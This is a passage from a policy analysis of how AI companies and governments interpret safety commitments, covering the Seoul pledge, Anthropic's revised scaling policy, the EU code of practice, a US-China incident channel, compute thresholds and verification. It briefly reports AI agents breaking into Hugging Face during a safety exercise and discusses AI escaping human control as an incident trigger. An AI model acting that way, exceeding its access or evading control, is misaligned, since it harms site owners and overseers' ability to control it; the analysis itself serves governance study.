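| xAI | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | It "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable" | 16% |

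If criminals used an AI model to cut off a region's electricity for a week, killing 300 people and causing $5 billion in damage, the harm would be well above xAI's threshold but far below OpenAI's. Meta would ask whether the criminals could have done it without the model. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, so it would probably not count the blackout. Google DeepMind's wording leaves it unclear whether the blackout would count.

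All five companies may nonetheless be complying with paragraph II, which required each to set its own thresholds. The pledge permits this variation, just as the Framework Convention permitted the choice that Norway and Ukraine made. As a result, the governments that announced the pledge did not obtain a common promise about how much harm is too much.

Developers may interpret the phrase "risks posed by a model or system" differently. OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's 2025 policy both let the company take its competitors into account. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, its own release would add little danger, so it might lower its safeguards too. On this marginal reading, the risks posed by a model include only the harm that people could not have done without it, while on an absolute reading they include all the harm that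 people could do with it.

The absolute and marginal readings can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose one company's model enables 100 criminal groups to make a toxin. A second company is about to release an equally capable model, which those 100 groups and five others could use. If the second company's threshold is 50 groups, it may not release the model under the absolute reading, because 105 groups could use it, but it may under the marginal reading, because the model adds only five. Ten more companies could each add another five groups without crossing their thresholds. The marginal reading therefore restrains only the first company to reach a dangerous capability, and that company may never have signed. Alibaba and DeepSeek, for example, had not signed when Stelling and colleagues wrote.

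Meta's condition that a model must "uniquely enable" an outcome is designed to depend on what the model adds to existing options, whereas xAI's count of deaths and dollars, as quoted, does not depend on what its rivals offer. The two companies could therefore classify the same release differently under the same pledge wording. Neither has publicly accused the other of misreading the pledge, so for now the difference appears only in their documents.

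Of the other seven companies, G42 scored 24%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%, and a framework that combined the best practice of all twelve would have scored 54%. The scores are low, but the standard was deliberately ambitious and the Seoul pledge never required companies to meet it. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. They rank Meta above Google DeepMind, whereas another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. They attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, while other assessments also count safety research and published test results.

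A developer can also have a good framework and still behave poorly. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. Grok 4 also exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published in August, omitted them. Stelling and colleagues do not show that xAI removed the thresholds because of this result. Either way, xAI changed its policy rather than reinterpreting it.

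### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that a spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a six-page card three weeks after the release and seems to have published a longer report in late June. A later update mentioned external testers but did not name them.

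On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Lord Browne of Ladyton. They called Google's delay in publishing the model card a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also objected that the card had no substantive detail on external evaluations, and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model.

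Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops Gemini, replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said that Gemini 2.5, like its other models, had undergone rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". But Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it on 25 March. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the other outside testers.

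The wording supports Google on the late model card. The companies promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", but set no deadline. The parliamentarians could reasonably answer that a safety report is most useful when people start to use the model, and that most readers would assume it comes out then. That argument shows that three weeks was too long a delay to serve the pledge's purpose, but not that Google violated its text.

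The complaint about the card's lack of detail has a similar weakness. Paragraph VII requires "public transparency" on how a company carries out the first six paragraphs, but sets no minimum. It also exempts disclosures that would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Google could have relied on that exception in its replies to Fortune but did not.

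Paragraph I of the pledge requires a company to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did. It adds that companies "should" consider external evaluations "as appropriate", for example by third-party evaluators, home governments or other bodies. It does not oblige a company to give any institute access before release. It is also unclear whether the UK government is Google's home government, which the pledge defines as the government of the country where the organisation has its headquarters. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the organisation that signed was Google, which is American.

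The expectation of earlier access came from the Bletchley summit. Four major developers agreed there to open their systems to testing before deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). It cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the institute the agreed access. The Seoul text came a month later and did not repeat the promise. Giving the institute the model after release may therefore have complied with the Seoul pledge while disappointing people who remembered Bletchley.

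Google's silence about who had tested the model is harder to defend. Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. A company may say that none do, but it must answer. Google did not respond in April when Fortune asked about the British and American institutes. The exception for commercial secrets, in paragraph VII, refers only to paragraphs I to VI, so it does not literally cover this duty. Google could still argue that paragraph VIII requires a general description of its process, not an account of each model, and it did eventually name testers. This is still the strongest charge in the letter, at least for the five months when Google withheld the names.

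The parliamentarians asked in future for a definition of deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, a fixed timetable for safety reports, and the names of all outside testers with the dates of their tests. The Seoul text contains none of these, so the letter was partly a request for a clearer pledge. Its first demand concerns the word "deployment", which A and B also disagreed about.

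The parliamentarians had signed nothing, so this dispute was between a signatory and the public it had made promises to. Other signatories behaved much as Google did. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research weeks after releasing the product, and researchers criticised Meta's model card for Llama 4 as too thin. In a treaty dispute, such practice would count under Article 31(3) only if it established the parties' agreement. Google might cite it as evidence that they had agreed on a relaxed reading, but several companies may just have been late.

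### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as "implicitly" requiring a temporary pause in training if the company could not keep up with its safety procedures. Later versions described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risks acceptable. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced the policy with one that omits this commitment.

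Anthropic's old promise was always conditional. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

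The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could take over its own research or dramatically speed it up, in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic does not yet match them. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. If Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because its models add little to an already high risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, must both approve.

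Anthropic mainly argues that a cautious developer that stops alone lets the least careful ones set the pace. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also reported that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies took so long that newer models appeared before they finished.

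In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, gives a personal account of the change. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching its next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the matching security standards by then without a pause that could last years. The old policy also pressured staff to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold. Karnofsky accepts that people easily got the impression that the company had bound itself, and adds that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

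Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them now think safety promises from AI companies are worthless. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, because they thought the new policy made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep, and they welcomed its new public reports on risk. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the reports.

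Anthropic openly announced this change to its own policy. Whether the new policy is compatible with the Seoul pledge depends on how the pledge is interpreted. Suppose Anthropic builds a model whose risks exceed its threshold and cannot reduce them, while a rival with weaker safeguards is a month behind. Paragraph IV has no exception for competition from rivals, so on its ordinary meaning Anthropic may not deploy the model. The 2026 policy would allow Anthropic to deploy it if the board and the trust approved.

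Anthropic could answer that the case has not arisen, since Karnofsky did not believe in February that catastrophic risk from existing systems was high. That would show that it has not yet deployed a forbidden model. But paragraph IV also obliges companies to set out processes for going ahead only if the remaining risks stay below their thresholds, and that duty applies even before a company has a dangerous model. Anthropic could also factor its rivals' behaviour into its threshold as one of the "other relevant risk factors" that the pledge allows, which amounts to the marginal reading.

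The best answer is in the pledge's introduction, which allows the companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to evolve as long as the companies publish their reasons. Anthropic did so at length. If paragraph IV is one of the "approaches", the company was free to revise it, and only the three general outcomes above the paragraphs are fixed. The first is that organisations "effectively identify, assess and manage risks".

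That reading fits the grammar, but it would let any signatory drop any paragraph by explaining why, which makes it hard to see why the companies "commit" to anything "at all". A narrower reading gives both passages some effect, because tests, safeguards and thresholds may evolve while the promise not to exceed the thresholds stays. This seems the better interpretation, and under it the 2026 policy falls short of paragraph IV, as did the exception of October 2024. OpenAI's allowance for competitors raises the same problem. Anthropic evidently disagrees, since its July 2026 summary of its voluntary commitments still linked the revised policy to the Seoul pledge.

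Anthropic has since been more cautious than its policy requires. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic's critics object that it no longer promises to do so.

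### The EU code of practice

Under the Seoul pledge, each company interprets its commitments for itself. At Anthropic, this is part of the job of the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Under the EU code of practice, the European Commission can reject a company's interpretation.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the AI Act treats as carrying systemic risk. About two dozen companies had signed by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an over-reach. Signing one chapter resembles a reservation to a treaty, but it does not reduce xAI's legal duties. The company must still obey the Act's rules on transparency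 and copyright, and show in another way that it does.

xAI accepted this chapter in particular, which is a little surprising because Stelling and colleagues gave its framework 5% for the treatment of risks, the lowest score of the twelve. The chapter sets a much higher standard. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a measure often counts as appropriate only if it is "at least the state of the art", although a signatory may use a less advanced method if it is enough to conclusively rule out systemic risk.

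The clause gives "appropriate" a specific meaning, which the Seoul pledge does not, though companies can still disagree about what the state of the art is. A developer whose model failed every simple test of biological knowledge might argue that those results rule out the risk. Anthropic could not argue this because its models pass most such tests, so it would need the more advanced methods.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Like the American refusal in Paris, Meta's refusal is a rejection of the text rather than a different interpretation of it. But Kaplan's claim that the code goes beyond the Act is an interpretation of the Act, which binds Meta whether or not it signs the code. If the Commission expects Meta to match the code's standards and Meta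 believes the Act requires less, they disagree about what the law means.

Companies can also keep their voluntary promises separate from their legal duties. Anthropic's voluntary policy covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, written for California's AI safety law (SB 53) and other regulations, also covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. The voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions to the compliance documents, so Anthropic uses the same phrase in two senses. This could matter in California, where a developer may have to pay up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

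The Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models began only in August 2026, too recently for a dispute to have produced a judgment from the Court of Justice. One foreseeable dispute is over the safety chapter, which commits signatories to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. A company that relied on the marginal reading could argue that its model's risks were acceptable because a rival's model already posed them, but in Europe it would have to persuade the Commission.

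## What counts as an incident, a threshold or proof of compliance

The United States and China have no shared authority like the European Commission to settle disputes over interpretation, so an agreement between them on testing or limiting AI would depend on how each country's officials apply its technical terms. Two governments can agree on the words "incident" or "training" and still disagree about which events and models they cover, even though these terms sound more exact than "fairness" or "human control".

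### The undefined "incident"

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published a definition of an AI incident for the channel they announced in September 2026. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that they also did not explain how the channel would operate or which agencies would use it. As of 17 November, just before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still gave no threshold for sending an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

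Treasury Secretary Bessent has described the channel in two ways. SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) reports that in September he proposed a mechanism for AI incidents that could affect national security. In November he spoke of each side promptly warning the other of serious incidents involving its own models. The two descriptions do not cover all the same incidents. If an American company's AI agent accidentally shut down a provincial hospital in China, that would be a serious incident involving an American model, but it might not affect national security. If terrorists used a French model to attack China's power grid, the attack would affect China's national security, but neither country would have an incident with its own model to report.

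Specialists who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson included accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI.

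In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. If they had instead entered a Chinese government website, copied some files and left, Washington would have owed Beijing a call under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's. If Beijing had discovered the intrusion without hearing from Washington, it might have mistaken an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this danger before the Shenzhen meeting, saying it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

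### A stolen model that nobody has used

Suppose someone copies the weights of an American company's best model on a Friday night. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. The company discovers the theft on Monday. It does not know who the thief is, and as far as anyone can tell, nobody has used the copy.

| Definition or rule | Does it cover the theft on Monday? |
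|---|---|
| Bessent's November description: serious incidents involving a country's own models | Unclear, since a theft without harm may or may not be serious |
| Chan's trigger: serious physical or economic harm | No, unless the company's own loss counts as economic harm |
| Elmgren and Koh's proposal | Only if the theft endangers life or property and requires an urgent large-scale response, and officials have not attributed it to a state |
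| Gomez and Machado's proposal | Yes, immediately |
| GCSP's proposal | Yes, within about 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Yes, within five days |
| Definition of a serious incident in the EU's AI Act | Probably not until harm follows |
| California's SB 53 | Not until someone dies or suffers an injury |
| China's rules on generative AI | No, because nobody has produced unlawful content |

The proposal closest to the actual channel is from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent large-scale response. They give the theft of weights as an example, but the thieves in it are not working for a state and the weights are already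 spreading across global networks. They would use other mechanisms for hostile acts that officials attribute to a state, and would keep arguments about attribution and any exchange of intelligence out of the channel.

This narrow scope makes sense because both governments fear accidents and criminals, so neither should have to make concessions to get the other to take part. But on Monday nobody knows who the thief is. American officials should call at once if they suspect a criminal gang, but they have a reason not to call if they suspect a Chinese intelligence service. Whether the theft belongs in the channel therefore depends on a judgement that the two sides may not discuss there, and Beijing could read silence as an accusation.

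Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, would require an alert before anyone has confirmed harm. Their framework has eight criteria. The first two are used to determine whether AI was a cause and whether the event falls outside the framework's scope, as military uses do. The third covers a short list of emergencies: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. Any of these leads straight to an international alert. The later criteria cover patterns of related events, the severity of harm, and near misses from which other countries could learn.

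They argue that the company that discovers a theft is unlikely to see what the thief does next, so a rule that requires confirmed harm would produce an alert too late to contain the damage. They compare their criteria with the AI Act and SB 53 and find this weakness in existing law. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's site, describes SB 53 as requiring companies to report the theft of weights. But that law applies only to a theft that results in death or bodily injury. The commentary's own proposed definition has no such condition.

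The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, and requires signatories to report them within five days. Initial reports under the code are due within two to 15 days, depending on severity, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Meta, which refused to sign the code, must still report serious incidents under the Act, but it could argue that a theft of weights that caused no harm is not one.

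China's 2023 rules on generative AI instead require companies to remove unlawful content, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. The thief has not generated any content, so these rules do not apply, although China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents might. But a safety framework that China published in September 2024 included the possibility that AI might escape human control, and a 2025 version made preventing this a principle, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A Chinese official could therefore want the channel to cover both runaway agents and an American chatbot that spreads content illegal in China, though few American officials would call the second an incident.

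A clause requiring reports of stolen weights would also affect the two countries unequally. Chinese developers have promoted models whose weights anyone may download, so there is nothing to steal. The duty to report would fall mostly on American companies, which keep the weights of their best models secret.

The United States might want to extend the word "theft" to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of this kind, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the accusation groundless. If the channel covered "stolen models" without defining the term, the United States could report distillation as an incident while China denied that the term applied.

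This confusion extends beyond diplomacy. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. They distinguish between hazards (dangerous conditions in a system), near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) and harm events. Under their working definition, both near misses and harm events are incidents. They study safety and rights, and exclude security cases in which outsiders compromise a system, so the stolen model falls outside their scope too.

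Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* puts shared definitions first among the tasks of a standing dialogue between the two governments. Even a good definition would not help a government that never learned of an incident. No American federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, and in China several agencies share the oversight of AI companies. Washington could fail to alert Beijing because it did not know about an incident, and Beijing could mistake the silence for a narrow reading of the agreement.

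### Counting to 10²⁶

Numerical thresholds seem to leave less room for such disputes. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Regulators measure it in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer may contest this. South Korea and China use reference points of roughly 10²⁶, according to GCSP.

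Suppose that states A and B agree to forbid the training of any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company in A builds a model with 500 billion parameters, which are its adjustable numbers, and pretrains it on 25 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Engineers estimate the cost of pretraining as 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. The cost is therefore

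6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

The company uses another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It also had an older model write some of the training text, which took 1.5 × 10²⁵.

| What the parties count | Total operations | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Pretraining and synthetic data | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
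| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| All three | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | No |

A would have trouble excluding reinforcement learning, which changes the model's parameters and is training in any ordinary sense, but including it does not by itself put the model over the limit. The dispute would be over whether generating the synthetic data counts toward the limit. A can argue that the older model was generating text without learning from it, and that the new model's training had not yet begun. B can answer that the limit is meant to restrain what models can do, and that the generated text made the new model more capable, as further pretraining would have done. Both arguments are defensible under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, though A relies more on the ordinary meaning of "training" and B on the treaty's object and purpose.

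The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 support B. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, they count pretraining, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work that enhances a model's capabilities. By that method, the company's total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. PPC Land describes the general test as whether computation contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. Synthetic data fits that test awkwardly, because generating text doesn't update the model's parameters until someone trains the model on it. A developer could also object that it discards much of what the older model writes and cannot say how much computation went into the part it kept.

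The guidelines interpret only EU law, so B could cite them as evidence of how one regulator counts but could not hold A to them. Pretraining alone would put this model at more than seven times the EU's threshold, which would bring additional duties. But under the agreement between A and B, the same count would determine whether the company may have the model at all, so A has a much stronger reason to count narrowly.

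Under the guidelines, a smaller model's total includes the computation used for any larger model it was distilled from, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If a company in B spent 10²⁴ operations distilling A's model, the new model's total would be more than 1.1 × 10²⁶ under this rule, but only 10²⁴ if B counted the distillation alone. A company that had distilled a foreign rival's model might not know the rival's total, and would have to admit to the distillation to include that total in its own.

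Even parties that agree on what to include can get different totals from different methods. The Commission accepts estimates based either on the model's design, like the one above, or on the use of the hardware. Suppose the company pretrained its model on 25,000 chips for 100 days, and that each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. Their theoretical maximum is

25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million seconds = 2.16 × 10²⁶ operations.

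Chips never reach this maximum, because they spend time waiting for data. If the company used 35% of it, the pretraining took about 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the first estimate. An inspector from B who assumed 50%, a rate that leading developers achieve, would get 1.08 × 10²⁶ and conclude that pretraining alone had broken the limit. The assumption about efficiency matters as much here as the argument over synthetic data. A treaty that specified only "10²⁶ operations" would settle neither question.

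Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a limit on training computation as an example because it is easier to discuss than a ban on "dangerous" development. They treat the size of pretraining as only a rough proxy for danger and expect that agreements may later have to cover other training stages or the use of finished models. As developers shift computation from pretraining to those stages, two sides that once interpreted a limit the same way could come to interpret it differently.

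### What inspectors could establish

A and B would also need a way to check each other's totals. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this into four tasks. An inspector must confirm that a developer did the work it declared, that the work followed the rules, that the developer's known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that it has no undeclared data centres. The paper proposes six "layers" of methods, each of which could in principle perform all four tasks. The methods are meant only for projects that use thousands of advanced chips over several months.

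| Layer | What it could show | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which programs, data and models the chips ran, in more detail than any other layer | Chips that both sides trust, which may mean replacing existing ones |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | New devices, and for the strongest versions new hardware next to the chips |
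| Sensors such as power meters, together with repeat runs of samples of the work | Whether the declared work is real and accounts for all that the chips did | New sensors, and separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations and false declarations that employees know about | Safe ways to report; little new technology |
| Interviews with employees | Conflicts between what staff describe and what their employer declared | Access to the right people |
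| National intelligence | Evidence on any of the four tasks, including undeclared data centres | No cooperation from the other side, though outsiders may find the evidence hard to check |

Baker and colleagues consider the three layers that rely on people nearly ready for use, but cannot say how effective they would be. With much more research, the technical layers could eventually provide stronger evidence of compliance. Because the layers are largely independent, several together would be more convincing than any one.

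Scher and Thiergart start from three claims that a government might want to check. Inspectors could use existing technology to find out where another country's AI chips are, by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could also track new ones from the factory. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that chips that could securely report their own location were at least two years away.

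To confirm that known chips are not training a very large model, inspectors could repeat parts of the declared work, or limit the rate at which data passes between groups of chips. The limit would leave enough capacity to answer users' questions but not enough to train a large model efficiently. To confirm that a safety test is authentic, they would run it in a sealed part of the chip and check that the model inside was the one in use. An authentic result would not prove the model safe, because tests of dangerous abilities are immature. One party could therefore prove that it had passed the agreed test while another doubted that the test meant anything.

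The two studies differ mainly in what they would use in place of trust. Baker and colleagues put more weight on technology that can verify compliance without revealing secrets. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often replace technology that does not yet exist, if governments have the political will to grant that access.

Neither approach would resolve the dispute over the company in A. At 35% efficiency, its reinforcement learning would occupy 5,000 of the chips for more than four months, and generating its synthetic data would occupy them for more than three. Inspectors with good equipment could probably measure both, but the parties would still have to decide whether generating the data counts. Baker and colleagues treat writing such rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

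### The same alarm, two conclusions

Verification yields probabilities, and parties that start with different suspicions will draw different conclusions from the same result. Suppose an agreement with several parties provides for a test that detects 90% of violations but also raises a false alarm at 10% of sites where there is no violation. The test raises an alarm at a data centre in A. If *p* is the chance of a violation that an observer assumed beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the chance afterwards as

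0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)).

An ally of A had put the chance that A was guilty at 5%. Its new estimate is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%. A rival had put the chance at 30%, and its new estimate is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. Neither has made a mistake, but the ally still thinks A is probably innocent and the rival now thinks A is probably guilty.

| Suspicion before the test | After a clear result | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
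|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 32% | 81% |
| 30% | 4.5% | 79% | 97% |

The two observers start 25 percentage points apart. A result with no alarm brings them within four points of each other, but one alarm moves them 47 points apart. A second alarm brings them closer again, which supports the case for several layers as long as the alarms are independent. The second alarm adds no evidence if a faulty power meter caused both.

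Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level a verifier might accept. To reach it after a single alarm, the rival would need a test with a false alarm rate of about 4%, while the ally would need one with a rate of about 0.5%. So the parties could also disagree about whether a proposed test is good enough to adopt.

So far this is a disagreement about facts. It becomes a divergent interpretation if the agreement allows some action on "evidence of a violation" and the parties read that phrase as setting different standards of proof. The rival may think it requires only that a violation be more likely than not, which 79% easily satisfies, while A may think it requires proof that leaves no serious doubt.

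For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest responses of increasing severity. The verifier could first ask for clarification, then investigate the site, company or employees more closely. After that, it could use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, or demand that A switch off some of its chips until the matter is clear. The other parties could also impose part of a penalty. The ally would probably stop at asking for clarification, while the rival might demand that A switch off the chips immediately.

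A pause would be expensive, and even by the rival's estimate about one such alarm in five would be false. With ten inspected sites and no violations, A would still have a 65% chance of at least one false alarm in each round of tests. A knows whether it has cheated, so if it has complied, it learns from the alarm only that the test is unreliable. If it then refuses further access, the others may count the refusal against it. Baker and colleagues note that governments have presumed violations of nuclear agreements from a lack of cooperation, and that an AI agreement could define refusal itself as a violation.

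### Inspection or espionage

An honest government may have other reasons to refuse. Inspectors of a missile base can count launchers without learning how to build one, but a developer's weights and training code are what a rival would most like to have. Baker and colleagues therefore want tests to run on hardware that releases only a little information, such as "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology non-profit.

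That protection weakens when a finding is ambiguous. The more intrusive steps release more information, and the last lets the verifier read the code, which Baker and colleagues accept would give up confidentiality. The rival, at 79%, would see a request for the code as the natural next step in an inspection. If A is innocent, it would see the request as a foreign government using a false alarm to get its most valuable secrets.

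Whistleblower programmes need little equipment but raise the same objection. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier has secured, where they could speak privately. Rewards, and even asylum, might encourage them to speak. But a foreign official who questions engineers in private and offers them money and asylum would look much like a recruiter of spies to the engineers' own government. In 2023 China extended its counter-espionage law to all documents and data that concern national security, so a Chinese engineer who answered an inspector's questions could be committing a crime unless the agreement and Chinese law both protected the conversation. Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides agree in advance on what employees may disclose.

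Intelligence gathering is the clearest case, because the side that does it sees it as part of verification and the other side sees it as espionage. The ABM Treaty dealt with part of this problem by allowing each side to use "national technical means of verification" and forbidding interference with them. It did not define the phrase, but everyone understood it to include satellites. Washington and Moscow also told each other where their nuclear bases were, although such a list could have helped an enemy choose targets. A register of data centres would carry a similar risk.

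Chips have already caused a dispute of this kind. In 2025, American lawmakers proposed that advanced chips for export should report their location, so that officials could detect smuggling. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American chipmaker, to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Scher and Thiergart regard location reporting as one of the less intrusive verification methods, since it needs no visits and might reveal only a chip's general whereabouts. The Chinese regulator still treated it as a security risk, although Beijing might accept the same feature in an agreement that applied to both countries, rather than in an American export control.

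## How drafting narrows the range of readings

States A and B could have avoided their argument over synthetic data by specifying in their treaty which computation counts toward the limit. Drafters have several tools for settling such questions in advance. American and Soviet negotiators tried most of them in the 1970s, and their best-documented failure involved the word "heavy".

### The "heavy" missile

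The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty and a companion agreement on long-range missiles on the same day in May 1972. Article II of the companion agreement, the *SALT I Interim Agreement* (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks), prohibited converting land-based launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The United States wanted to keep the Soviet Union from replacing small missiles with larger, more destructive ones. But the agreement did not define "light" or "heavy" because the Soviet delegation had refused to accept a definition.

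On the day of signature, the American delegation therefore stated for the record that it would consider a missile heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service on either side. That was the Soviet SS-11, at 69 cubic metres. The Soviet Union soon began to replace it with the SS-19, which measured about 100 cubic metres, according to *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank.

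Under the American definition, the SS-19 was a heavy missile and Article II prohibited the replacement. Washington raised the matter with Moscow in early 1975, but the Soviet delegation had made clear in 1972 that it did not accept the American statement. A July 1979 State Department report, included in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), concluded that the missile's size was "not a violation".

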